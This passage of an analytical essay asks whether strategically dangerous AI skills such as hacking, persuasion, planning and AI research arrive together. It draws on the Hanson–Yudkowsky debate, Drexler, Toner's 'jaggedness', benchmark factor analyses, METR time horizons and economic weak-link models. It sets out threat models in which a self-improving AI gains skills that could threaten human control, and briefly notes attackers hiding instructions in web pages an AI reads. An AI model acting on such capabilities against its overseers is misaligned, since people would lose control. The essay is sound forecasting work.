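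AI Impacts considers this argument weak too, because people have invented many simple things and large jumps are still rare. The argument would need evidence that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. If developers already have the algorithm and are only short of hardware, progress should be fairly steady.

Skills that share an algorithm don't necessarily arrive close together. DeepMind's AlphaZero used one method to learn chess, shogi and Go, but the company trained it separately for each game. The three skills arrived together because DeepMind chose to train for all three, and it could have waited ten years before trying shogi.

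Hanson doubted that any small set of insights would matter so much. He calls the general issue *lumpiness*, which Bergal (2019), in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, explains as the extent to which AI will advance through a few big improvements rather than a steady series of small ones. In the 2008 debate, he distinguished a system's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, its many small modular ones. He thought AI improved mostly by accumulating content, and he saw AI research as endless variations on a few recycled architectures. Twenty deep insights about architecture, each making a system twice as effective, would together make it about a million times as effective, but he considered even that nowhere near enough for one project to leave the rest of the world behind.

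Yudkowsky agreed that much depended on how far the problem "compresses to large insights," but he thought Hanson treated AI systems as sealed boxes that behave like people and merely cost less. Developers can open the box, enlarge the brain inside and redesign it.

Hanson mainly argued that no single project would race ahead of all the others. He could easily imagine the whole AI industry growing very quickly. He even thought history gave reason to watch for a transition of several years, after which the world economy would grow a hundred or a thousand times faster. So someone can accept his view of innovation and still expect many skills to arrive at about the same time across many companies.

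Skills can arrive close together if each one needs many small parts. Yudkowsky attributes to the AI researcher Peter Cheeseman the idea that general AI mostly doesn't work until all its parts are in place, and then changes as dramatically as the step from chimpanzee to human. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI needs 100 parts and researchers find one a month in random order. If each of Bostrom's six skills needs only one randomly chosen part, the first and last skills arrive about six years apart on average. If each skill needs 30 randomly chosen parts, the average gap is only about six months, because almost every skill needs a part that researchers find near the end.

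This calculation assumes that a skill is useless while any part is missing, which is probably too strict. But it shows that Hanson's thousands of small insights imply a long gap between the arrival of different skills only if those skills need different insights, or need only a few each. A database of chemical reactions is content that helps with chemistry but not persuasion, while a better way to train neural networks helps with both.

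*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the debate, compared the two men's predictions with what had happened since and concluded that Hanson probably did a little better. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts entered by hand, was a dead end. But he expected AI projects to remain so different that an improvement to one would seldom help another. Hanson expected designs to converge, and they did. Most projects now use neural networks, and a great many use one design, the transformer. According to the review, an improvement to transformers can help with speech recognition, language and images.

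Hanson's success here supports a view more often associated with Yudkowsky, that skills share a cause. If companies build nearly everything on one design, one improvement can raise many skills at once. More hardware also helps with nearly every skill, though not necessarily by the same amount. Yudkowsky thought in 2008 that a desktop computer might be enough to run a mind about as capable as a person's, but the review credits most of the progress since 2012 to running older methods on far more hardware.

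Hanson's record is also mixed. Bergal reports that in 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was a century or several centuries away, which now looks much too long. Someone can be right that progress comes in small steps but badly wrong about their pace.

### AI that builds the missing skills

Bostrom claims that an AI good at improving intelligence could give itself the other superpowers. His argument relies on feedback and doesn't require a simple algorithm. An AI that is better than people at building AI can use that skill to become even better at it.

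AI Impacts replied in 2018 that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely become fast and persistent enough to dominate the world. It said it would take the argument more seriously if someone produced a quantitative model in which realistic numbers led to very fast growth. Researchers have since built such models, including Davidson's, so that second point is now weaker.

Hanson's favorite counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that people could use computers to build better tools for building computers. By 1968, his team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If tools that improve tools could let a small group take off, Engelbart's group was very well placed to do it. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need a few key insights and also thousands of small ones from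 a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought AI would differ from Engelbart's tools in how quickly and directly a system's output improves the system itself, since a better mouse makes an engineer slightly more productive but no smarter.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three senses: the ability to do most of what human minds can do, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction and planning. He relies on the first sense when he infers that a superintelligence would be good at building AI, and on the second when he describes intelligence growing in proportion to itself. An AI that was good only at planning might never learn to handle people. A commenter replied that nothing stops an AI from improving several abilities at once, and suggested that a few features of the mind might account for most human reasoning.

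The commenter is right that the feedback loop doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity, because an AI only needs to get better at AI research. But the loop can therefore run for some time without improving other skills. An AI that spends its first year making AI research more efficient will end the year excellent at AI research and perhaps no more persuasive than before. It will become more persuasive soon afterwards only if it or its developers work on persuasion, and if research can supply what it lacks. For some skills, that may be experience nobody has recorded.

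### Drexler's separate services

Drexler accepts that AI will automate AI research, but doesn't expect one agent to do it and gain every skill for itself. He starts from the premise that advances in AI will let people gradually automate all human tasks. Those tasks include the parts of AI research that people still do, so advances in AI will gradually automate that research too. This reasoning doesn't require a single machine that rewrites itself, because research consists of many tasks, such as proposing designs, testing them and monitoring systems in use, and different systems can do them.

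He calls the result *comprehensive AI services*. Companies would offer translation, engineering design and thousands of other services, including developing new ones. Together these would amount to general intelligence, although no single system would need to have it. His main example is translation. An excellent translation system might need deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, but developers could train it to use that knowledge only to translate.

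Hanson welcomed Drexler's report in *How Lumpy AI Services?* and noted that it dealt with a different kind of lumpiness. Hanson had argued that innovations tend to be small, while Drexler argues that tasks are separable, so no one system has to do a great many of them. Hanson compared this to the question of how big companies become. Companies buy many things from outsiders when they have no good reason to make them in-house, though Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels expected each industry to end up as a monopoly.

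Some of the critics Hanson quotes think the tasks will merge. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected services to come first, since structured systems tend to be available sooner and to need less computation. But he thought the history of deep learning showed that a system trained as a whole eventually beats one assembled from parts. Another critic argued that if many services need similar faculties, combining them would be more efficient. Peter McCluskey thought that having people check each subtask might delay something like a cure for cancer by hours or months, and worried that such delays could tempt developers to use a unified agent. Hanson replied that even the best machine-learning systems have a lot of internal structure and that systems with a wider scope will need more.

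The general-purpose models that companies now sell look more like what Shah expected, since one model can translate, write programs and interpret images. But even if Drexler were right about the products, the arrival gap could still be short or long. He says his account assumes nothing about the pace or order in which AI will automate research tasks. Ten companies could release ten superhuman services in the same month, and once AI was good at developing new services, the time between releases would probably shrink.

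Separate services might instead lengthen the danger lag, the time dangerous skills take to do damage. If one company sells planning, another sells persuasion and nobody openly sells hacking, a person or an AI that wanted all three would have to assemble them. That would leave more time for the skills to affect economic growth. But Drexler himself warns that services could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build.

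### Toner's jagged frontier

The most detailed case for skills arriving apart is Helen Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the published version of a talk she gave in October 2025. Toner works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research center at Georgetown University. She starts from the observation that AI keeps getting better but also keeps failing in confusing ways. *Jaggedness* is this unevenness, measured against what people find equally hard. In 2024, for example, leading models could answer about half of a set of PhD-level science questions but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Such examples go out of date quickly, but Toner's argument depends more on her reasons for expecting new ones.

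One reason to expect the skills to arrive apart is that some answers are easier to check than others. Developers now train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training reinforces those that score well. This works very well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often do the scoring. There is no similar score for a business strategy that might take years to show results. Even a plan for a child's summer is hard to score, since it depends on friends, dates, reviews and which camps still have places.

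Some work also depends on context that is hard to give to a model. Toner contrasts source code, which is already text, with the work of a colleague who manages her center's finances through several awkward university websites. Some of the guidance is out of date, and the colleague has to know whom to ask about an exception and whether to email or phone them. An AI system that learned all this for Georgetown might have to start again at another university.

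A model could be equally skilled at laboratory research, dealing with the public and military work, but safe to use only in the laboratory, where scientists don't have to worry that someone is trying to trick it. When a company's AI deals with the public, attackers can hide instructions in a web page or message that it reads. Armies face opponents with strong reasons to find such weaknesses.

Physical work is the remaining cause, and Toner thinks it affects many jobs that people consider mental. An event planner can do most of the job by computer but will probably do it better after walking around the venue. Some materials science research suits robots, which can mix a compound and measure its properties automatically. But Toner's husband is a chemist whose work involves building a part, finding that it doesn't quite work and building another. An experienced colleague could advise him by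 video, which counts as remote work, but the advice would draw on decades of handling equipment.

These causes suggest a rough order for the strategically relevant skills. AI research involves a lot of code, often has measurable results and is usually done among people who want the AI to succeed. Hacking is also easy to check, since it's clear whether an attack got in, although defenders may fight back. Long-range strategy has the same problem as business planning. Raising productivity across the whole economy involves all four difficulties, including a great deal of physical work. If this order is right, the skills will arrive at different times, and the one that shows up in growth statistics will be among the last. This is only an inference from the nature of the tasks, however, and AI could add a good deal to growth through software alone.

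Toner reports two reasons for expecting AI to overcome its remaining weaknesses. One is the prospect of a *drop-in remote worker*, an AI system that can do everything a human remote worker can. Employers could use it wherever they now use a person, without reorganizing their businesses. The other is automated AI research, which could find ways to fix whatever AI was still bad at. Toner accepts that AI may eventually be better than people at most or all things, and that it may be very disruptive before then. But she asks whether drop-in workers will arrive before AI has already transformed everything else. If they don't, companies that are good at working around AI's weaknesses will gain a large advantage in the meantime, and the order in which skills arrive will affect who holds power.

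This is a sensible answer to people who point to drop-in workers. A system that can do everything a remote worker can do exists only after the last remote skill has arrived, so we can't infer from the idea of one how far apart the skills were. Automated AI research is a more serious challenge, because it could change when the skills arrive. It might well find ways to learn from answers that are hard to check. It would help less with an unwritten university procedure or a part that a machine shop has to make. Attackers could also use better AI.

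### Causes, dates and new training methods

The arguments conflict less than they seem to, because some are about whether the skills have a shared cause and others are about when they arrive. The table also shows how well each argument would apply if developers replaced today's training methods with very different ones.

| Argument | Mainly about | If training methods changed |
|---|---|---|
| General intelligence is one thing | Shared cause | Unaffected, since it assumes no particular method |
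| Humans gained many abilities at once | Shared cause | Unaffected, since the evidence is biological |
| One simple algorithm | Shared cause | Weaker if deep learning was supposed to be the algorithm, stronger if the new method was |
| AI research produces the other skills | Timing | Unaffected, provided AI can still do the research |
| Hanson's many small parts | Separate causes | Mostly unaffected, since it rests on the history of innovation |
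| Drexler's services | Separate systems | Learning and competence remain distinct, but products might merge or divide |
| Toner on checking and context | Timing | Weaker if AI could learn from vague feedback or on the job |
| Toner on hostile settings and physical work | Timing | Mostly unaffected |

A shared cause makes AI skills more likely to arrive close together, but doesn't determine how long the gap between them will be. The evidence for a shared cause is now fairly strong, at least for current systems, because so many of them use the same design and benefit from the same hardware. That cause might disappear if developers replaced the design with separate methods for language, robotics and research, since one improvement would no longer help with all three.

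The arguments about timing matter more for using growth as a warning, but they are also more fragile. AI is currently better at mathematics and programming than at other skills largely because of reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check. A method that learned well from occasional, vague comments, as a new employee does, could quickly bring business planning and political strategy much closer to that level. It would help less with physical work, so AI could gain the skills that threaten people's control at about the same time, while much of the economy still lacked robots.

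## What tests of AI systems show about bundling

If AI skills have a shared cause, models that are better at one skill should tend to be better at the others. Researchers can check this because developers and outside organizations have given hundreds of models the same standard tests, or benchmarks. Models' scores on different benchmarks are correlated, even more strongly than people's scores on different tests. But only a few rough measurements are relevant to the arrival gap.

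### How to find a general factor

The method comes from psychology. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and suggested that a single general ability explained it. In people, one dimension typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac applied the method to 591 language models and 12 tests. The average correlation between two tests was 0.73, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement, and a general factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variation. They preferred to call this factor general "achievement" because they found little sign that the models could reason about unfamiliar problems.

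Picture a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. The researcher rescales every column to the same average and the same spread, then finds the weighted total of the columns that varies most between models. This total is the first *principal component*. If there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation r, its share of all the variation is

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

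If 12 tests are unrelated, r is 0 and the share is 8 percent, or one twelfth. If r is 0.8 across the 12 tests, the share is 82 percent.

Factor analysis works in much the same way but sets aside whatever is specific to a single test. It treats each score as a multiple of the model's general ability plus a remainder. If the remainders on different tests are related, one factor isn't enough, and the researcher adds more. To decide when to stop, many researchers generate tables of random scores and keep only the factors that are larger than those in the random tables. Other rules give different numbers of factors. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that one team found three factors in the scores of 29 models and another found eight in the scores of 60.

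### Scores that rise together

Zhu's own study, the most careful recent one, uses a public leaderboard as of July 6, 2026, with 12 benchmarks and 421 model configurations. Each configuration is a model at a particular setting for how much effort it puts into an answer. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. One component accounts for 79 percent of the variation in those scores, and the second accounts for less than it would if the scores were random.

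Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, such as professional assignments and banking requests. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific programming, searching long texts and following instructions. The four paid-work benchmarks don't form a factor of their own under the rule Zhu chose in advance, and they correlate with the academic benchmarks almost as strongly as with each other. If the skills that raise output were separate from the rest, these four should have formed their own factor.

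An average score doesn't capture all the ways AI models differ. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. The average of the other scores explained 77 percent of the variation, and a set of three factors explained 81 percent. The gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance, although it reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which fit the scores worse. The three factors also improved predictions for most of the academic benchmarks, so the gain isn't evidence of a special economic skill.

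Part of the general factor is that newer models are better at everything. Zhu estimated how much each score tends to rise with release date, subtracted that trend, and repeated the analysis to see whether a model that is unusually good *for its time* on one test is also unusually good on others. The first factor's share of the variation that the tests have in common fell 14.9 percentage points, from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. With so few configurations, the true fall could be anything from zero to more than 30 points. When Zhu counted each model once, instead of once per setting, the fall was 24.1 points.

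Other researchers have made similar adjustments, and a substantial general factor remained each time. Zhu reports that when Ryan Kearns adjusted for model size on an older leaderboard, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. When Krakauer removed the time trend from five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent.

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, argues that the general factor has recently weakened. Krakauer bases this on a separate analysis of each period, using four benchmarks, one each for general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

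| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that the factor was strongest when every developer was mostly making models larger, and weakened when some began training models specially for reasoning. That's plausible, but the last row rests on four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm anything. Four models can produce at most three components, so the first would hold at least a third of the variation even if the tests had nothing in common. The best models were also close to full marks on some of these tests, and once all models score around 90 percent, a few odd questions determine the ranking. When Krakauer pooled the models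 from all periods, the first component's share never fell below 90 percent.

Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from scores on five benchmarks and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. Almost any set of models would average about −0.25, because the general factor weights the five tests almost equally, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero. The negative average is therefore little evidence for Krakauer's conclusion that the models specialize underneath the general factor. The positive correlations that remained, between hard science questions and competition mathematics and between school arithmetic and programming, are more informative.

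Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, compared benchmarks in pairs. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch cautions that these correlations depend heavily on the range of the models' release dates. A 2025 model will outscore a 2019 model on almost any test, so benchmarks that cover many years of models will seem more closely correlated than benchmarks that cover one year.

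All these findings are correlations. They make it unlikely that the tested skills have entirely separate causes, though hardly any of the benchmarks come close to testing persuasion or political strategy. They can't show a gap between when one skill arrives and when another does, because the method rescales every test to the same average. After that, a test on which the typical model scores 5 percent looks just like one on which it scores 90 percent.

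### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds that could explain a general factor. In the *deep* world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In the *contingent* world, there are many separate abilities, and work on one does nothing for the others. Developers pay to improve them all because customers want models that can do many things.

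If a company's models gain 20 points a year in mathematics, programming and translation, nobody can tell from the scores alone whether a single improvement caused all the gains or three teams worked on them separately. The history of AI includes examples of each. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, whereas language models that had only learned to predict text from the web overtook specialized systems at many language tasks.

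The "Claudiness" of the title is a small second component in the scores behind Epoch's capabilities index. The main component captured about half the variation, while Claudiness was barely larger than chance would produce. Models that rank high on it are good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks, but worse at interpreting video and at the hardest mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the bottom five were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write software, and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Epoch counts this as a bit of evidence for the contingent world.

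Developers' heavy spending on specialized training material is stronger evidence against bundling. They would have less reason to buy practice problems for one industry after another if practice in one improved performance in all. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the material might also be producing broad improvement.

One way to tell the worlds apart would be to test models on something unusual that no developer has trained them for. If scores still rose with general capability, the deep world would look more likely. But outsiders don't know what models have seen in training, so they can't be sure a test is unusual. People also pay more attention to benchmarks on which the leading models do badly, which could make skills look more separate than they are. A developer could run a cleaner experiment by training two copies of a model identically, except for giving one extra practice at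 hacking, and then testing both on persuasion and planning.

The release of reasoning models, which began in 2024, was something like a natural experiment. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares four measures of progress before and after it. Progress sped up on Epoch's capabilities index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The reasoning models began with a jump in performance and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. The trend didn't change on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers hadn't focused their training on conditions like these, so the result fits the contingent world. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before the change, so it could have missed a real acceleration.

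In the deep world, as in the arrival-gap model, the arrival gap can be long or short. In the contingent world, the gap depends on what developers pay for. They might pay for every skill at once, and Epoch thinks they can keep doing so as long as growth and investment continue. Or they might neglect a skill for years. Customers aren't asking for models that can take over a government, so commercial demand should tend to bring economically useful skills first. But some dangerous skills are also commercially useful. Security companies will pay for hacking, and AI developers want automated AI research for their own use.

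### Turning time horizons into arrival gaps

An estimate of the arrival gap requires dates, or a measure that people can convert into dates. METR's time horizons are the best available. METR hires skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, records how long they take, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve for each model, which in simplified form is

odds of success = e^(β × log₂(h / t))

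Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon and *β* is the steepness of the curve, which averages about 0.6 on METR's software tasks. When *t* equals *h*, the odds of success are even. Each doubling of task length divides them by about 1.8. So a model with a two-hour time horizon completes about 65 percent of one-hour tasks and 23 percent of eight-hour tasks.

Even among software tasks, performance is somewhat uneven in ways these percentages don't show. METR tested an agent based on GPT-5, with a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

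The curve is also fairly shallow, so a skill arrives gradually. A model's time horizon has to double more than seven times for its success rate at tasks of a given length to rise from 10 to 90 percent. That takes a little over four years at seven months per doubling, and just over two years at 3.6 months. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) similarly describes METR's evidence as a jump from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding in just a few years.

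In METR's July 2025 comparison of different kinds of work, time horizons for science questions, mathematics and programming were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubling every two to six months. Time horizons for computer use were fifty times shorter. That gap is smaller than the more than hundredfold growth in time horizon needed for a model to go from failing most tasks of a given length to completing most of them. If success rates fall as steeply with task length for computer use as for software, a model that completes 90 percent of hour-long software tasks will complete about 23 percent of hour-long computer-use tasks.

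This is close to the middle stage of Kokotajlo's account, in which AI can do everything badly. In the arrival-gap model's terms, the distance between the two skills is smaller than the distance each must cross. But if time horizons varied by a factor of a thousand across the economy, the same AI model would complete only about 2 percent of hour-long tasks in its weakest area, so there would be no stage at which AI could do a little of everything.

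For some benchmarks, METR had only an overall score and had to assume a steepness of 0.6. It left out video questions because the length of a video barely affected how often models answered correctly. The comparison also omitted most of the skills needed in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR had so few examples of lagging skills that it couldn't tell whether such skills usually catch up. But it found that progress was at least exponential in every area it examined, and thought that time horizons of seconds or minutes might grow to days or weeks within five years.

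Whether a lagging skill catches up depends on how fast it improves. Epoch found acceleration mainly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Toner gives this kind of checking as one cause of jaggedness. If other skills sped up less, they have probably fallen further behind. Epoch couldn't establish whether they did, because few benchmarks in other fields have run for long enough.

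METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. On tasks with checkable answers, the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, and time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). On programming and optimization, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. They did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

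These results bear directly on whether skills arrive together, because they show one kind of skill present and another still missing at the same date. They establish which came first, but not how long the gap is. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so judgment might be several months or several years behind programming.

Estimates of individual models' time horizons are much less certain than the trend. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her software forecasts much too conservative. But the plausible range for the Opus 4.6 estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the 27 hours that METR reported in November, on different tasks, is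 close to her January forecast.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent. The time horizons could be 2.3 times too long or too short if the error were as large as the variation between people. At the November pace, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress. Errors of this size in opposite directions for two skills would shift the gap between them by almost nine months. That matters little if the gap is two years, but it could easily create or hide a gap of six months.

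### Puzzles, freelance projects and AI research

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The model scored 79 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), and 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The index consists of freelance projects that clients paid for, and the score is how often evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as a human professional's.

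As Lewis argued, a percentage on a benchmark has no fixed relation to ability, and one test may contain more hard items than the other, so the scores don't show that the model is about twice as good at puzzles as at paid work. The dates are more useful. Leading models scored under 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3 when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. The best agent scored 2.5 percent on the Remote Labor Index when Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), and AI was still failing at more than 95 percent of remote freelance projects in April 2026, according to MIT FutureTech. So between the spring of 2026 and November, AI went from close to useless to fairly good at both puzzles and paid work.

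This is more direct evidence of simultaneous arrival than any correlation. However, people who design benchmarks usually choose tasks that current models can't do, so scores on any two benchmarks released around the same time will start near zero. If models then improve quickly, the two skills will seem to arrive together. An older test might have shown that one of them had already been useful for years.

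Scores on the Remote Labor Index may also reflect a lagging skill catching up. If freelance projects followed METR's curve for software tasks, 13 months at the November pace would have raised the score from 2.5 percent to about 18 percent, less than half of Fable 5.2's score. The comparison is rough, because freelance projects are messier than METR's tasks and may follow a curve with a different shape.

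AI research combines many skills, although Bostrom's list treats improving AI as one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's own agents complete research tasks without human help. The estimated success rate was 79 percent for tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimates by task length. In October, agents completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, they completed 35 percent, up from 13 percent.

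The dates of these figures allow a rough estimate of arrival gaps. If success on the shorter tasks rose steadily, it passed 35 percent a little over three months before success on the longer tasks did. Doubling task length therefore delayed success by about as long as METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, even though OpenAI used different tasks and methods.

The gap between types of task is probably longer. The odds of success on two-to-four-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months. If the odds of success at writing serving code rise at the same rate, the success rate will go from 25 to 79 percent in about 16 months. That could happen sooner if OpenAI concentrates on that work, or much later if agents lack an ability that more training of the same kind won't give them. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, so the success rates may be higher than they would be on a random sample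 of research tasks.

A success rate also leaves out the cost. Some researchers' agents used up to $23,000 of computing a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). A leading AI company may find that worthwhile years before an ordinary business would, so the same skill can help build better AI well before it is useful to the rest of the economy. The company can also have people write serving code during the 16 months in which agents can watch over training runs but can't reliably write that code.

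## How AI skills become economic growth

Economies, like AI companies, still depend on people for work that AI can't do. *Weak links* are hard-to-automate tasks that limit total output however productive the other tasks become. They are one reason a skill that AI has clearly demonstrated may barely change economic growth. Businesses also take time to adopt new technology, and GDP doesn't measure some of the effects when they do.

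### Why weak links hold back output

The failure of a rubber seal called an O-ring destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and economists have since used the accident to illustrate weak links. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) discusses the idea through the work of Stanford economist Charles I. Jones. Jones points out that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive. The US economy kept growing at about 2 percent a year per person, even though someone who had known in 1970 how cheap computing would become might well have predicted that most workers would be obsolete.

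Single jobs have weak links too. Jones (2026) recalls in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more, because they do more than read scans.

How much weak links limit output depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily producers switch from one thing to another when the other's relative price falls. With an elasticity of one half, a 10 percent fall in the relative price of a task leads firms to use only about 5 percent more of it, so they spend less on it.

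At that elasticity, output behaves like the average speed of a journey. Suppose a trip takes ten hours, five on a highway and five on mountain roads. An infinitely fast highway would cut the trip to five hours and double the average speed, but no improvement to the highway could do more than that. Likewise, if a share *s* of all spending goes to tasks that become infinitely productive, and nothing else changes,

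output rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − s)

Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so making it infinitely productive would raise output by about 2 percent. Making half of all tasks infinitely productive would double output, and doing so for 90 percent of tasks would multiply it by ten.

The formula assumes that nobody who loses a task to a machine helps with the tasks that are left. If people did all the work to begin with, and all the freed workers move to the remaining tasks, the factor becomes 1 / (1 − *s*)². The gain is then about 4 percent when *s* is 2 percent of tasks, fourfold when it is 50 percent, and a hundredfold when it is 90 percent. The true factor is probably between those given by the two formulas, since a programmer can become an electrician but needs time to retrain.

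Suppose AI takes over another five percentage points of the original tasks every year. Counting only growth from automation, the formulas give:

| Year | Share automated by year's end | Growth if freed workers do nothing | Growth if they all move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 11% |
| 9 | 45% | 9% | 19% |
| 10 | 50% | 10% | 21% |
| 16 | 80% | 25% | 56% |
| 19 | 95% | 100% | 300% |

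Automation proceeds at a constant pace, but growth speeds up because each additional five percentage points of automation removes a larger part of what still limits output. If workers freed by automation do nothing, growth takes nine years to reach 9 percent, the level Kokotajlo used to illustrate a noticeable acceleration, but if they all find other work at once, growth passes that level in the first year. How early growth would provide a signal therefore depends heavily on how quickly people change jobs.

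By Christiano's test, this is a slow takeoff. In the column where freed workers do nothing, output doubles over years 13 to 16, before it first doubles within a single year, in year 19. But if AI took over the same 95 percent of tasks within one year, and businesses used it immediately, output would rise twentyfold in that year. That would be a fast takeoff, with no earlier acceleration as warning. The total gain is the same in both cases, and weak links spread it out over time only if some of them last longer than others.

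### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Five points a year is far faster than automation has ever been. In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Jones and Christopher Tonetti, also an economist at Stanford, estimate the historical rate and project it forward. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Machines improve faster than people, so they gradually take over more tasks.

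They assume an elasticity of 0.3, which makes weak links stronger than in the calculations above. Their general formula for making some tasks infinitely productive, with no other changes, is (1 / (1 − s)) raised to the power σ / (1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity. It gives very different answers for different elasticities:

| Elasticity | Gain from automating software, 2% of GDP | Gain from automating all cognitive labor, a third of GDP |
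|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The evidence for a low elasticity is fairly good. The studies that Jones and Tonetti cite estimate the elasticity between capital and labor at 0.3 to 0.7, and in their model the elasticity between tasks must be lower still. Jones and Tonetti also point to the share of income that goes to the owners of computers, which rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computers are widespread. This should happen if people buy more computing as it gets much cheaper, but not enough more to make up for the lower price.

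Their measurement of past automation is much less reliable. No agency records how many tasks machines have taken over, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks each industry has needed over many decades and estimate how automated each one was at different dates. In US private business, the automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, or less than 0.7 points a year. They combined this with official productivity data and calculated that machines had been improving at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Without new automation after 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity, which is output growth that doesn't come from extra capital or labor.

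Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic." If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum advantage of machines falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The results have also changed between drafts. A summary of a February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), says automation accounts for around half of past growth.

In the simulations, automation speeds up research as well as production. New ideas improve machines, machines take over more tasks, and higher output funds more research. When machines improve at the same rate as in private business since 1950, annual growth in income per person rises only from 2 percent to about 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, people are 13 percent richer than they would have been with constant growth.

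In the fastest case, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth is already 4.2 percent in 2020, when the simulation begins, and rises to 6.1 percent in 2030 and 9.6 percent in 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income shouldn't be taken literally, but even this explosion takes about 40 years. Jones's slides from May 2026 show a later run of the fastest case, in which growth reaches 7.3 percent in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040.

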